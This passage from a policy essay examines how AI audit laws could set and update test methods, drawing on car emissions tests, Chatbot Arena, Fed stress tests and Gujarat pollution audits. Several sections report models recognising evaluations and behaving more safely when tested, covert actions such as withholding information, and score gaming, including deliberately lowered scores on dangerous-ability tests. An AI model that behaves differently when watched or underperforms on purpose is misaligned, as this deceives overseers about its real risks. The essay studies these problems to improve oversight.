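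The center has problems besides money. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November 2026 that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. It also had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). One director lost the job within days of being hired, and the next resigned after a few months. Two former officials said the White House had asked staff to report to it informally. Some people told the news agency that this could bring the center more influence and money, while critics feared that politics would affect its findings. A House committee voted in June to establish the center in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). That could make it harder for an administration to reshape the center.

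The UK AI Security Institute has a budget of about $80 million a year, roughly eight times CAISI's, according to the Associated Press. It builds its own tests, including the simulated network attack. It is therefore better placed than CAISI to revise methods, but British law does not require developers to let it test their models, nor does it require auditors to adopt its methods.

The European AI Office has the legal power to design new tests but few people to run them. Its 40 safety staff could complete 32 evaluations a year if each took five people three months and the staff did no other work. But they also have to read safety frameworks, investigate incidents and check the work of outside contractors.

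Private evaluators such as METR can change their methods without waiting for a regulator. METR has considerable expertise, but its existing tasks are already too short to measure the best models reliably, and it still needs people to write longer ones. It also depends on developers for access.

There may not be enough qualified people to staff all these organisations. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports the view of Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team. This may be too strict for an audit of one narrow question, but it suggests that a new regulator could compete with auditors for the same few specialists. These organisations would probably do more good by lending each other staff, or sharing tests once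 they are built, than by each developing its own tests.

### Legal tools for changing a method

Legislators have several ways to let test methods change without passing a new law each time. One is to delegate the details to an agency. This can still be slow. New York City needed more than a year to turn its hiring-software law into a formula, even though the formula was mostly division. An agency could move faster if it wrote its general requirements as binding rules but kept the list of approved tests in a separate document that it could revise after a short consultation.

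A law can also refer to standards that someone else maintains, as the Illinois law does. An auditor in 2028 can then use that year's practices, but nobody is required to decide when a practice has become outdated.

US federal agencies generally have to name a particular edition when they adopt a private standard in a regulation. A later edition has no legal force until the agency amends the rule. This prevents a private body from changing the law without public oversight, but a rule that cited FrontierMath's first version would have preserved all its errors. An agency could reduce this problem by requiring testers to apply published corrections, while still deciding for itself whether to adopt an entirely new test.

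Legislators can also set an expiry date for audit requirements. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* explains that the requirements in the June draft would end three years after the law passed unless Congress renewed them. Developers would have had up to a year to hire an auditor and would then have needed two audits a year, so the requirements could have expired after about four audits of each company. Congress might use the deadline to improve the law, or it might fail to act and let the audits end.

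It would be safer for individual tests to expire while the duty to undergo an audit continues. For example, a regulator could approve a test for 12 months and require evidence that it is still hard enough and free of serious errors before renewing it. If the regulator missed the deadline, auditors could use a substitute and explain their choice, and developers would still have to be audited.

The June draft required revoking the licences of auditors with obsolete methods, but this works only if the agency has enough specialists to notice when methods are obsolete. The draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, although Congress would still have had to provide the money in a separate budget law.

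Since 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes to a medical device along with the device itself, so that the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. An AI auditor could similarly propose in advance to add longer tasks once any model solves 80% of the current ones. The regulator would approve this rule for updating the test and check afterwards that the auditor had followed it. This works for changes that people can foresee, but an entirely new kind of danger would still need a new decision from the regulator.

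### Duties that age more slowly

Much of an audit law does not depend on any particular test. A rule that developers may not pay auditors according to the result will make as much sense in 2036 as in 2026, and so will duties to keep records, report the methods used and disclose conflicts of interest. The drug law of 1962 has lasted because it leaves the design of trials to others.

This is a strong argument for a law that sets such duties now, even if nobody can yet say which tests will matter in two years. But it does not show that the law can leave out tests altogether, because an independent auditor with full access can still use a bad test, and reporting that test in full does not make the model safer.

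Even duties about access can become outdated if they are too specific, for example if they cover only a model's written reasoning. Researchers at Transluce varied the apparent identity of a model's user and found small changes in its behaviour. The written reasoning of older models sometimes showed that they had recognised the user, but Transluce's head, Jacob Steinhardt, told Krywko that this is "no longer visible" in newer ones. A law limited to written reasoning would therefore have become less useful within a few generations of models.

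A broader right of access would last longer. The European rules, for instance, can give testers everything the developer's own employees can use, so if the company builds a better tool for examining its models, testers can ask for that too. Chiodo adds that documents are of little use without access to the people who understand them, and testers are unlikely to stop needing those people.

### Measuring how quickly tests expire

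Tests of mathematics and programming, such as FrontierMath and SWE-bench, may become outdated faster than tests of dangerous abilities. Researchers could check this by keeping a public record of the tests used in audits. The record would date each test's release, its first serious error, the correction, and the point at which it stopped being difficult for the best models. Regulators would record how long they took to approve a replacement.

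In January 2028, auditors in Illinois could run the best tests of 2026 alongside current ones, on the same models and with the same access. They would use both the old harness and a current one to find out whether the tasks or the elicitation had become outdated. Lawmakers would have less reason to fear writing a method into law if the old tests led to the same decisions about safeguards for nearly every model, but the argument for a fixed method would be much weaker if they missed dangers that the new tests found.

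The choice between a regulator and auditors would then depend largely on how quickly each could act. If a typical test remained useful for 14 months, a regulator that replaced faulty tests in two months could reasonably set common methods, but a regulator that took 18 months would usually be requiring tests that no longer worked. California's agency could provide some of the first evidence of how quickly a regulator acts, if it publishes the dates when approved auditors ask to change their methods and when it answers.

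## Does fixing the tests in advance make them easier to game?

A test can fail long before models outgrow it if developers know what is in it. If a legislature writes the tasks into a statute or a regulator publishes a full protocol, every developer can see them.

A developer that has seen the test tasks can train its model on them, sometimes by accident, as when the answers to SWE-bench Verified ended up in training data. A developer can also submit a version made for the test and sell customers a different one. Or the model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, even if nobody at the company wanted it to. Keeping the tasks secret is a good defence against training on them, but it does little to stop a developer from submitting a special version, and a model may recognise that it is being tested even when the tasks are new to it.

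Gaming can raise or lower a score, depending on the test. Developers want a high score when an auditor measures how often a model refuses harmful requests, so gaming raises it. A high score on a test of a dangerous ability may oblige the developer to add safeguards or delay a release, so gaming lowers it. High scores on such tests are therefore fairly believable unless the answers have leaked, but low ones need more checking.

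### How much of a test has to leak

Suppose a model truly refuses 80% of harmful requests and the pass mark is 90%. The developer knows some of the test questions and has trained the model to refuse all of those. If k is the known share of the questions and r is the true refusal rate, then:

measured refusal rate = k + (1 − k) × r

If the developer knows 60% of the questions, the measured refusal rate is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 92%, and the model passes. If it knows 10%, the rate is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%, and the model fails. The developer would need to know half of the questions to reach the 90% pass mark. If the model truly refused 88% of harmful requests, the developer would need to know only a sixth, so a small leak matters most when a model is already close to passing.

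The formula assumes that training on the known questions has no effect on the others. If the training taught the model to refuse harmful requests in general, r would rise too, and the developer would have made the model safer. An auditor can check whether this happened by adding new questions. A model that refuses 80% of harmful requests has less than a 1% chance of refusing 90 or more out of 100 new ones. The auditor should also include some harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

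In a test for a dangerous ability, a developer that knows some of the tasks in advance can lower the score instead of raising it. If a model can do a share c of the tasks but fails every task in the share k that the developer knows, its score is (1 − k) × c. A model that can do half of the tasks would score only 20% if the developer knew 60% of them. If the law required extra safeguards for scores above 30%, the developer would not have to add any.

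### Cars in the laboratory and on the road

Car emissions testing provides the longest record of how well a fixed, public test works when companies gain a lot from a good result. In the EU, carmakers measure official fuel consumption and carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions in a laboratory, under a procedure that specifies how the car is driven. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research nonprofit, has compared the official figures with drivers' actual fuel use.

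Real fuel consumption was 9% above the official figure in 2001 and 42% above it in 2016, according to Wheels Within Wales' *Mileage gap widens between test and true figures*, which reports an earlier edition of ICCT's *From laboratory to road*. A later edition, which covers about 1.3 million cars in eight countries, puts the gap at 39% in 2017. Official emissions of new cars fell from 170 to 119 grams of CO2 per kilometre between 2001 and 2017, a drop of 30%. Adding the gaps to these figures gives about 185 grams in 2001 and 165 in 2017, a drop of about 11%. This calculation is rough because the two gaps come from different editions, but it suggests that most of the official improvement did not occur in real driving.

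Some of the gap has causes other than gaming. CarExpert's *The green tech that's more than three times dirtier* reports that the European Commission expected a gap, because a laboratory cannot fully reproduce traffic, weather, air conditioning and driving styles. But these factors would explain a steady gap more easily than one that more than quadrupled. Carmakers had years to learn which changes would improve the laboratory result, and many of these changes were legal.

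The EU introduced a more realistic test in 2017. Among cars registered in Germany in 2018, the gap between official and real emissions was 33% under the old test and 8% under the new one, according to newmobility.news' *ICCT* (2024). The new test made the gap much smaller, but ICCT (2024) found that it had grown to 14.1% by 2022. Over those four years, official emissions fell by 7.3% and real ones by 2.3%. The gap grew by about 1.5 percentage points a year, not much slower than under the old test, although the German figures are not strictly comparable with those for eight countries.

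Plug-in hybrids, which can run on a battery or on fuel, have a far larger gap. ICCT's *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* found that in 2023 they emitted about five times their official CO2 value on the road, mainly because the official method overestimates how often people drive on electricity. That is a fault in the method rather than gaming, though a company can profit from it by selling more plug-in hybrids.

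The Volkswagen scandal of 2015 was outright fraud and involved different pollutants, nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's diesel cars met the American limit in the laboratory, but the US Environmental Protection Agency found that they emitted up to 40 times the limit on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide were affected. Repeating the official test could not have exposed the fraud, because the cars passed it. The first evidence came from researchers at West Virginia University, whom ICCT had commissioned to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads. Two of the cars, both Volkswagens, were far above the limit.

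### Picking the best of 27 versions

For some time, Chatbot Arena was the most influential ranking of AI models. Members of the public type in a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into a score for each model, allowing for the strength of its opponents.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million of these contests and found that the organisers let a few companies test many versions in private and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google had 10 over the same three months. The researchers found no private versions from academic laboratories.

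A company can gain from this even if its versions are all equally good, because every score depends partly on luck. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

The identical copies' scores had margins of error of about ±20 points. If these are the usual 95% margins, the standard deviation is about 10 points. The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution averages about two standard deviations above the mean, so a company that entered 27 identical copies could expect its best score to be about 20 points too high. In an audit with a pass mark, a model with a 10% chance of passing by luck would have a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts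 (1 − 0.9^10).

Private testing also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Chatbot Arena data, while 83 models with openly available weights together received less than a third. When the researchers increased the share of this data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little at other tasks.

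Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained to its organisers, so they had an interest in the outcome. But anyone could repeat the experiment with identical copies.

Chatbot Arena has no fixed list of questions, since users write new ones every day. Companies could still train for it by learning what kinds of questions people ask and what kinds of answers they like. An auditor who replaces every question each year but keeps the same style of question could have the same problem.

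Singh and colleagues recommend that the organisers publish every score permanently and limit each company to a stated number of private versions at a time, such as three. An audit law could easily include similar rules. The auditor could also record a digital fingerprint of the model's weights during the test and later compare it with the fingerprint of the model that customers use.

### Models that recognise a test

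In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can distinguish tests from real use. They collected 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions, and asked each model which was which. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, counting ties as half. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1.

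The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's other models. If that trend continues, tests that work today may become less reliable as models improve, even if nobody leaks a question.

These scores come from asking the models directly, which Li and colleagues treat as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. The scores are reliable only if the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked. A model may also notice a test without acting on it. Li and colleagues cite some earlier studies that looked at what models write in their reasoning without being asked. Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned being evaluated in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming. Anthropic reported that the share for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training.

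A study that Apollo Research and OpenAI published in September 2025 provides some evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. The researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, not to take covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from users. In tests, the rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the trained models also mentioned more often that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this made covert action less likely. The tests therefore probably overstate how much the training reduced covert action, though it may still have worked well.

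Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, offer similar evidence. Li and colleagues cite the Claude Mythos Preview card on the possibility that a model may recognise a test without saying so in writing, in which case counts of written remarks would understate how often this happens. They also cite the Claude Opus 4.7 card as one of several studies in which a model's behaviour on safety tests changed when researchers altered the internal signals linked to recognising a test.

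The refusal formula can show how this might affect an audit. Suppose a model refuses every harmful request when it suspects a test and 80% of them otherwise. If it suspects a test in 80% of the auditor's conversations, it will refuse 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 96%, of the harmful requests in the audit. If it never suspected a test in ordinary use, the audit would overstate its refusal rate by 16 points. But models can also mistake real conversations for tests, and in one part of the study by Li and colleagues they did so about half the time. If this model did the same, it would refuse 90% of harmful requests in ordinary use, and the audit would overstate the rate by only six points. The error depends on how much more often the model suspects a test during an audit than in ordinary use.

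Li and colleagues note that a model may also behave worse in a test because it believes its actions have no real consequences. An auditor therefore cannot correct for evaluation awareness by subtracting a fixed number of points.

### Secret questions, surprise tests and checks in real use

Secret questions become less secret each time an auditor uses them. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 questions and draws 100 at random for each audit of the same developer. After seven audits, the developer could have seen about 52% of the collection (1 − 0.9^7). In the refusal example, that is enough for the model to pass the eighth audit, which would come three and a half years after the first if there were two audits a year. The auditor could delay the problem by never giving a developer the same question twice, but the collection would then run out after ten audits.

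A contract can forbid a developer from keeping the test questions, and the EU's rules let the Commission require a developer to switch off its logging. Neither measure helps once a question is public. Secrecy has another advantage for tests of dangerous abilities, because detailed tasks about making a weapon could help people who want to make one.

Surprise tests are a better defence against special versions. An auditor could open an account as an ordinary customer and test whatever model the developer is selling that day. This cannot replace an arranged audit, because a customer's account gives no access to unreleased models or to versions without safety filters, and the developer may close the account if it notices hundreds of dangerous requests. But the auditor could run the same harmless tasks on both the submitted model and the public one, and ask the developer to explain any difference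 too large to be chance.

Checks in real use are the most direct way to find out whether a test predicts anything. According to the European Environment Agency, the EU has required new cars since 2021 to carry a device that records fuel use and distance on the road, and the Commission must monitor the data to make sure the laboratory figures remain representative. Coverage was poor at first. CarExpert reports that most manufacturers supplied data for less than 5% of the cars they registered in 2021, though Jaguar Land Rover supplied it for 43% and Ford for 34%. An AI law with a similar duty would have to specify how large a sample developers must provide and have someone else choose the sample.

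An auditor could use such a sample to correct the official result. The ICCT has called for a correction mechanism for cars, according to Clean Energy Wire (2024). If a model refused 92% of harmful requests in an audit but 80% in a fair sample of real use, the regulator could hold the developer to the lower figure. Auditors would need a way to protect users' privacy, and the real requests might be easier or harder than the test requests.

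Real use is a poor guide to rare dangers. Hardly any customers try to make a biological weapon, and by the time one succeeds it is too late to learn from the data. Checking tests against real use also can't inform the decision to release a model, because the check happens after release.

An auditor can partly avoid this problem by replaying real conversations with a new model. OpenAI researchers have proposed removing the last answer from an old conversation and having the new model write its own. Li and colleagues tried this and found that the original model's style still affected how much the conversation seemed like a test, even after they replaced the last nine messages. They recommend using conversations from the same family of models where possible, which requires the developer's cooperation.

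Researchers with access to a model's internal workings could instead suppress the signals linked to recognising a test and see whether its behaviour changes. This is a strong reason to give auditors access to weights, since nobody can do it through an ordinary customer account. But the technique is new, and suppressing those signals might change something else in the model.

### What the Federal Reserve decided to publish

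Developers can reasonably object to a secret test because they can't prepare for it. American banks have made the same complaint for years about the stress tests run by the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank.

In a stress test, the Fed estimates how a large bank would fare in an imaginary severe recession. It uses 21 models to project the bank's income and losses over nine quarters. The result helps determine how much capital the bank must hold, meaning funds, mostly from shareholders, that can absorb losses. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) gives the basic calculation:

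stress capital buffer = starting capital ratio − lowest projected ratio + four quarters of planned dividends

If a bank's capital ratio starts at 12% and would fall to 9% in the test's recession, and the bank plans to pay dividends worth 0.5%, its required buffer is 3.5%. A bank that knew the Fed's equations could look for assets whose losses they underestimate. Buying those assets might lower its required buffer while increasing its risk.

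The Fed had published its scenarios and general descriptions of its models, but not the complete equations. American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models* reports that the Fed feared publishing them would make the test less meaningful. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025), critics argued that the models and scenarios were in effect legal rules, on which the public should have been able to comment, and trade associations sued in December 2024. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish the equations, variables and coefficients, and to invite comments every year on the scenarios and on any material change to the models.

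The Fed's governors disagreed about the proposal. Waller (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, supported it because it would make the Fed more accountable, increase confidence that the process was fair and bring in suggestions for better models. In its proposal, the Fed also said that banks would be able to plan their capital better and investors would learn more about the banks' risks.

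Barr (2025) voted against the proposal and gave his reasons in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*. He expected banks to move into assets whose risks the models underestimate and to make their balance sheets look safer for the test. If they all did this, they could end up holding the same assets, which would create a new danger to the financial system. Banks might also copy the Fed's models and neglect their own risk analysis, which he called a "model monoculture". He warned that banks would object to whatever raised their requirements and keep quiet about errors in their favour, so their yearly comments would gradually weaken the test. He also pointed out that the proposal acknowledged gaming would increase but did not estimate by how much.

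Some in the banking industry reply that a bank that avoids assets the Fed considers risky is complying with the rules, not gaming them. They are right if the Fed's models measure risk well. Where the models are wrong, avoiding those assets lowers a bank's capital requirement without making the bank safer. Similarly, training an AI model to refuse the kinds of request in a published test is gaming unless the model also refuses similar requests elsewhere.

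The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, argues that a transparent stress test would have considerable benefits and few drawbacks. It was responding to Daniel Tarullo, a former Fed governor, who had suggested that the threat of gaming might justify no longer using the test to set a binding requirement. Barr made a proposal similar to Tarullo's, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed’s Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025). Separating the requirement from the test would reduce the incentive to game it, but would also give supervisors more discretion, which is what the banks objected to.

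The Federal Reserve (2026) adopted the changes on 30 September 2026. The vote was 6 to 1 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*), and the Fed will now average each bank's results over two years. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks each year, and the Fed will use whichever causes the bigger loss (TNOnline, *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*). This should make it harder for these banks to prepare for just one. The Fed doesn't expect the changes to materially affect total capital, while Barr still thinks they will seriously weaken the test. Neither can be sure yet, because the first test under the new rules will be in 2027.

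AI regulators can strike a better compromise than the Fed could. A bank needs the equations to predict its capital requirement, but a developer can prepare for an audit without seeing the questions. It needs to know which dangers the auditor will test for, how the auditor will score the results, what the pass mark is and how to appeal. A developer that failed could see the questions and ask independent experts to review them, and the auditor would then retire those questions. This would be expensive, but the errors OpenAI found in FrontierMath suggest that some appeals would succeed.

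Timing can also make tests harder to game. The Fed's 2025 proposal would move the date when it records each bank's balance sheet from 31 December to 30 September, to leave time for comments. If the scenarios are published only after that date, banks can criticise them but cannot rearrange their assets for that year's test. Similarly, an AI developer could give the auditor a final version of its model before the tasks were published. Everyone could then examine the tasks, but the developer could not train that version on them. It could still train its next model on them, so the auditor would need new tasks for each audit.

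Barr's point that publication is irreversible also applies to AI. A regulator that begins with secret tasks can publish them later, but it can't make a published task secret again.

### Who sets a method and who gets to see it

Someone other than the person who sets a method can decide whether to publish it, and any body that might set methods could leak a test or keep it secret.

| Who sets the method | How developers might learn the tasks | How the tasks could stay secret |
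|---|---|---|
| Legislature | It prints them in the statute | It names the danger and the pass mark and has an agency keep the tasks |
| Regulator | It publishes the whole protocol for comment | It publishes the scoring rules and rotates a confidential set of tasks |
| Auditor | It uses the same tasks every year for the same client | It writes new tasks and limits who can see them |
| Auditor with state approval | The state publishes the auditor's application | The auditor submits the tasks in a confidential annex |

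The threat of gaming is a good argument against putting tasks in a statute, but a much weaker one against letting a regulator set them. A small auditing firm that reuses its tasks to save money could be easier to prepare for than an agency with a large confidential collection. The firm's staff may also take jobs with the developers they used to audit.

An auditor can fix a test in advance without showing it to the developer. It could deposit its tasks, scoring rules and planned analysis with the regulator in a sealed file before the audit begins. This would also stop the auditor from quietly changing the pass mark after seeing the results.

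If every auditor uses the same secret tasks, a single leak spoils every audit, and a developer gains more from obtaining the tasks. When each auditor uses its own tasks, a leak affects only that auditor's clients. However, a developer that can choose its auditor may not need a leak, because it may be able to pick one whose tasks its model is more likely to pass.

### Measuring the effect of publication

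Auditors could measure how much publishing test questions raises scores by giving every model two sets of questions, one public and one secret. They would write all the questions together and choose at random which to publish, so that the sets were equally difficult. They would then repeat the test on new models for several years and report both scores, much as ICCT tracks the gap between vehicles' laboratory and on-road results.

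If the model's refusal rate were 90% on the public questions and 80% on the secret ones, about 200 questions in each set would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates were 85% and 80%, each set would need about 900 questions. Regulators could publish far more of their tests if the two scores stayed within a few points of each other for several years, but they would have a strong case for secrecy if the public score rose well above the secret one within a year or two.

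This comparison would not detect evaluation awareness, because a model might recognise both sets as tests. To detect it, auditors would have to place the same requests both in an obvious test and in ordinary-looking work, and use a method like that of Li and colleagues to check that the ordinary-looking version was harder to recognise as a test. They would also need a sample of real use that the developer had not chosen. If models behaved the same way in all three settings, recognising a test would matter much less. If they behaved worse in real use, even a completely secret test would be misleading, and regulators would have to rely more on internal access and monitoring after release.

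## Can auditors set their own methods if developers choose and pay them?

Keeping test tasks secret doesn't help if a developer can pick an auditor whose usual methods are likely to give the result it wants. Suppose a law requires extra safeguards for any model that at least doubles a novice's chance of success at a dangerous laboratory task, and a new model multiplies that chance by 2.1. One auditor normally runs laboratory trials, another has biologists grade novices' written plans, and a third uses a computer simulation of the laboratory. From their earlier reports, the developer expects them to estimate the multiplier at 2.4, 2.1 and 1.7, respectively. It hires the third, whose estimate falls below 2, so the model is judged not to need extra safeguards. This can happen even though all three auditors are honest, and the third may never learn why it was chosen.

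If the auditors' errors are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, the lowest of three estimates will on average be about 0.85 standard deviations below the truth, and the lowest of five about 1.16. A developer can get this full advantage only if it sees the estimates before choosing an auditor, but it can get some of it if it knows which auditors tend to estimate low. If all auditors used the same method, the developer would gain less by choosing among them, because their estimates would differ mostly by chance.

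An auditor that the developer pays, and that wants next year's contract, also has a reason to prefer the milder of two defensible methods. The Illinois law forbids fees that depend on the audit's result, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best experiment on this conflict of interest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to hire private auditors, who visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the pollution and report to the factory and the regulator. The written rules were strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify any that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

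The auditors had little freedom over their methods. They measured a set list of pollutants with standard procedures and reported the results in a fixed format. But Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that they often filed false reports. The researchers had independent engineers measure the same pollutants at the same places soon after the auditors' visits. Under the ordinary system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, which probably attracted less attention than very low readings would have.

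Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. This gap is also evidence that some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They chose 233 of the plants at random and made four changes there over two years:

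1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, instead of a fee from the plant.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

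Auditors under the new system were 23 percentage points less likely to report a false pass, which cut the rate from 29% to about 6%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. The regulator punished the worst offenders most severely, so those plants had the most to lose from an honest report. Honest audits of AI developers might have less effect if nobody acted on the findings.

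### Which change made the difference

The first three changes began together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that the accuracy payments helped further in the second year, but that evidence did not come from random assignment.

They argue that the changes depended on one another. Without repeat checks, an auditor could have taken the higher fee without doing the work, or accepted a bribe. Auditors known to be lenient would still have won more business if they had not been randomly assigned. At the old price, even an assigned auditor could not have afforded to do the work. A government that copied only one of the changes, such as the central pool, could not count on the same result.

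The old system already rotated auditors and threatened them with the loss of their certification, two safeguards that people often propose for AI auditors. These safeguards were clearly not enough, though the rate of false reports might have been even higher without them.

Fixed methods were not enough to keep auditors honest either, which weakens the argument that a legislature or regulator could solve the problem of paid auditors by telling them exactly what to measure. But fixed methods did make the lies easy to catch. If an auditor falsified five readings, there was a 67% chance that the engineers would repeat at least one of them (1 − 0.8^5), and a second reading of the same pollutant at the same outlet could expose the lie.

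Repeat checks would catch less if AI auditors chose their own methods. A second team that repeated a weak test would get the same reassuring result. If the team used a different method instead, officials would have to work out whether any difference in the results came from bias, method or chance.

An AI auditor can also favour its client without falsifying anything. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who suggest that auditors cannot be impartial when they are deeply involved in their clients' interests. The Gujarat experiment is strong evidence that payment and selection can corrupt an audit. But the size of the effect may be quite different for AI, and Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors.

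### Shopping for credit ratings

Like AI auditors, credit rating agencies have considerable freedom over their methods. An agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, and the borrower usually pays for the grade. A borrower can ask several agencies for a preliminary view and then hire the most generous one, a practice known as ratings shopping.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies from 2011. Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors, gave to the same companies. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by borrowers probably had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of debt sold to investors. The agency's internal surveillance team judged the obligations more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team did, and the difference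 between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

These studies are better evidence of pressure to please a client than of shopping, which is harder to observe because outsiders rarely see the ratings a borrower turned down. Neither study was an experiment, so other differences between the agencies or the teams may explain part of the results. But Strobl and Xia found the pattern we would expect if payment influenced judgement.

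In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement under which the credit rating agencies had to charge for their ratings upfront. An agency has less reason to be generous if it gets paid even when the borrower dislikes its preliminary view. An AI law could require developers to pay for an auditor's initial work whatever happened next, and to disclose every auditor they had approached. Disclosure would matter more, because it would let outsiders ask why a developer had turned an auditor down.

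### What the White House accord leaves to companies

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use;
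- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them as well;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary and, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and agree on the method with it. The company also designs the controls, so an auditor could pass a company that had promised little, as under the Illinois law.

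Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the signatories did not define who is qualified to do the audits, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. Desai heads a firm that sells AI assessments, so she would benefit from rules that favoured established assessors, but she describes the gap accurately.

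The signatories plan to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. If those standards fill the gap, the companies under audit will write the rules for their own auditors. The board committee is a more promising safeguard because it gives the auditor someone to report to besides the managers whose work is being audited, but the committee's members still sit on the company's board.

### Evaluators inside the companies

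Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised more than the accord requires. In mid-September, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside the company with access similar to an employee's. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Accenture also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to encourage companies to adopt Anthropic's AI tools. Anthropic's and Accenture's press releases did not address this potential conflict. Nobody has shown that it affected the evaluation. A ban on fees that depend on audit results would not cover it, because the pressure would come from Accenture's other business with Anthropic.

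OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September. Evaluators had been asking for this kind of access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced its contracts with the four outside assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cooling-off periods. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company also presents the programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord.

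Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff will work at OpenAI and review how well the company's own tests detect problems such as deception. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing and equipment. OpenAI approves the staff, decides whether to grant requests for more access and can ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can publicly report which requests OpenAI refused.

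Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's. The two sides intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

Apollo will send a team of six to OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the team will investigate whether models try to subvert the systems meant to control them, and that Apollo may publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

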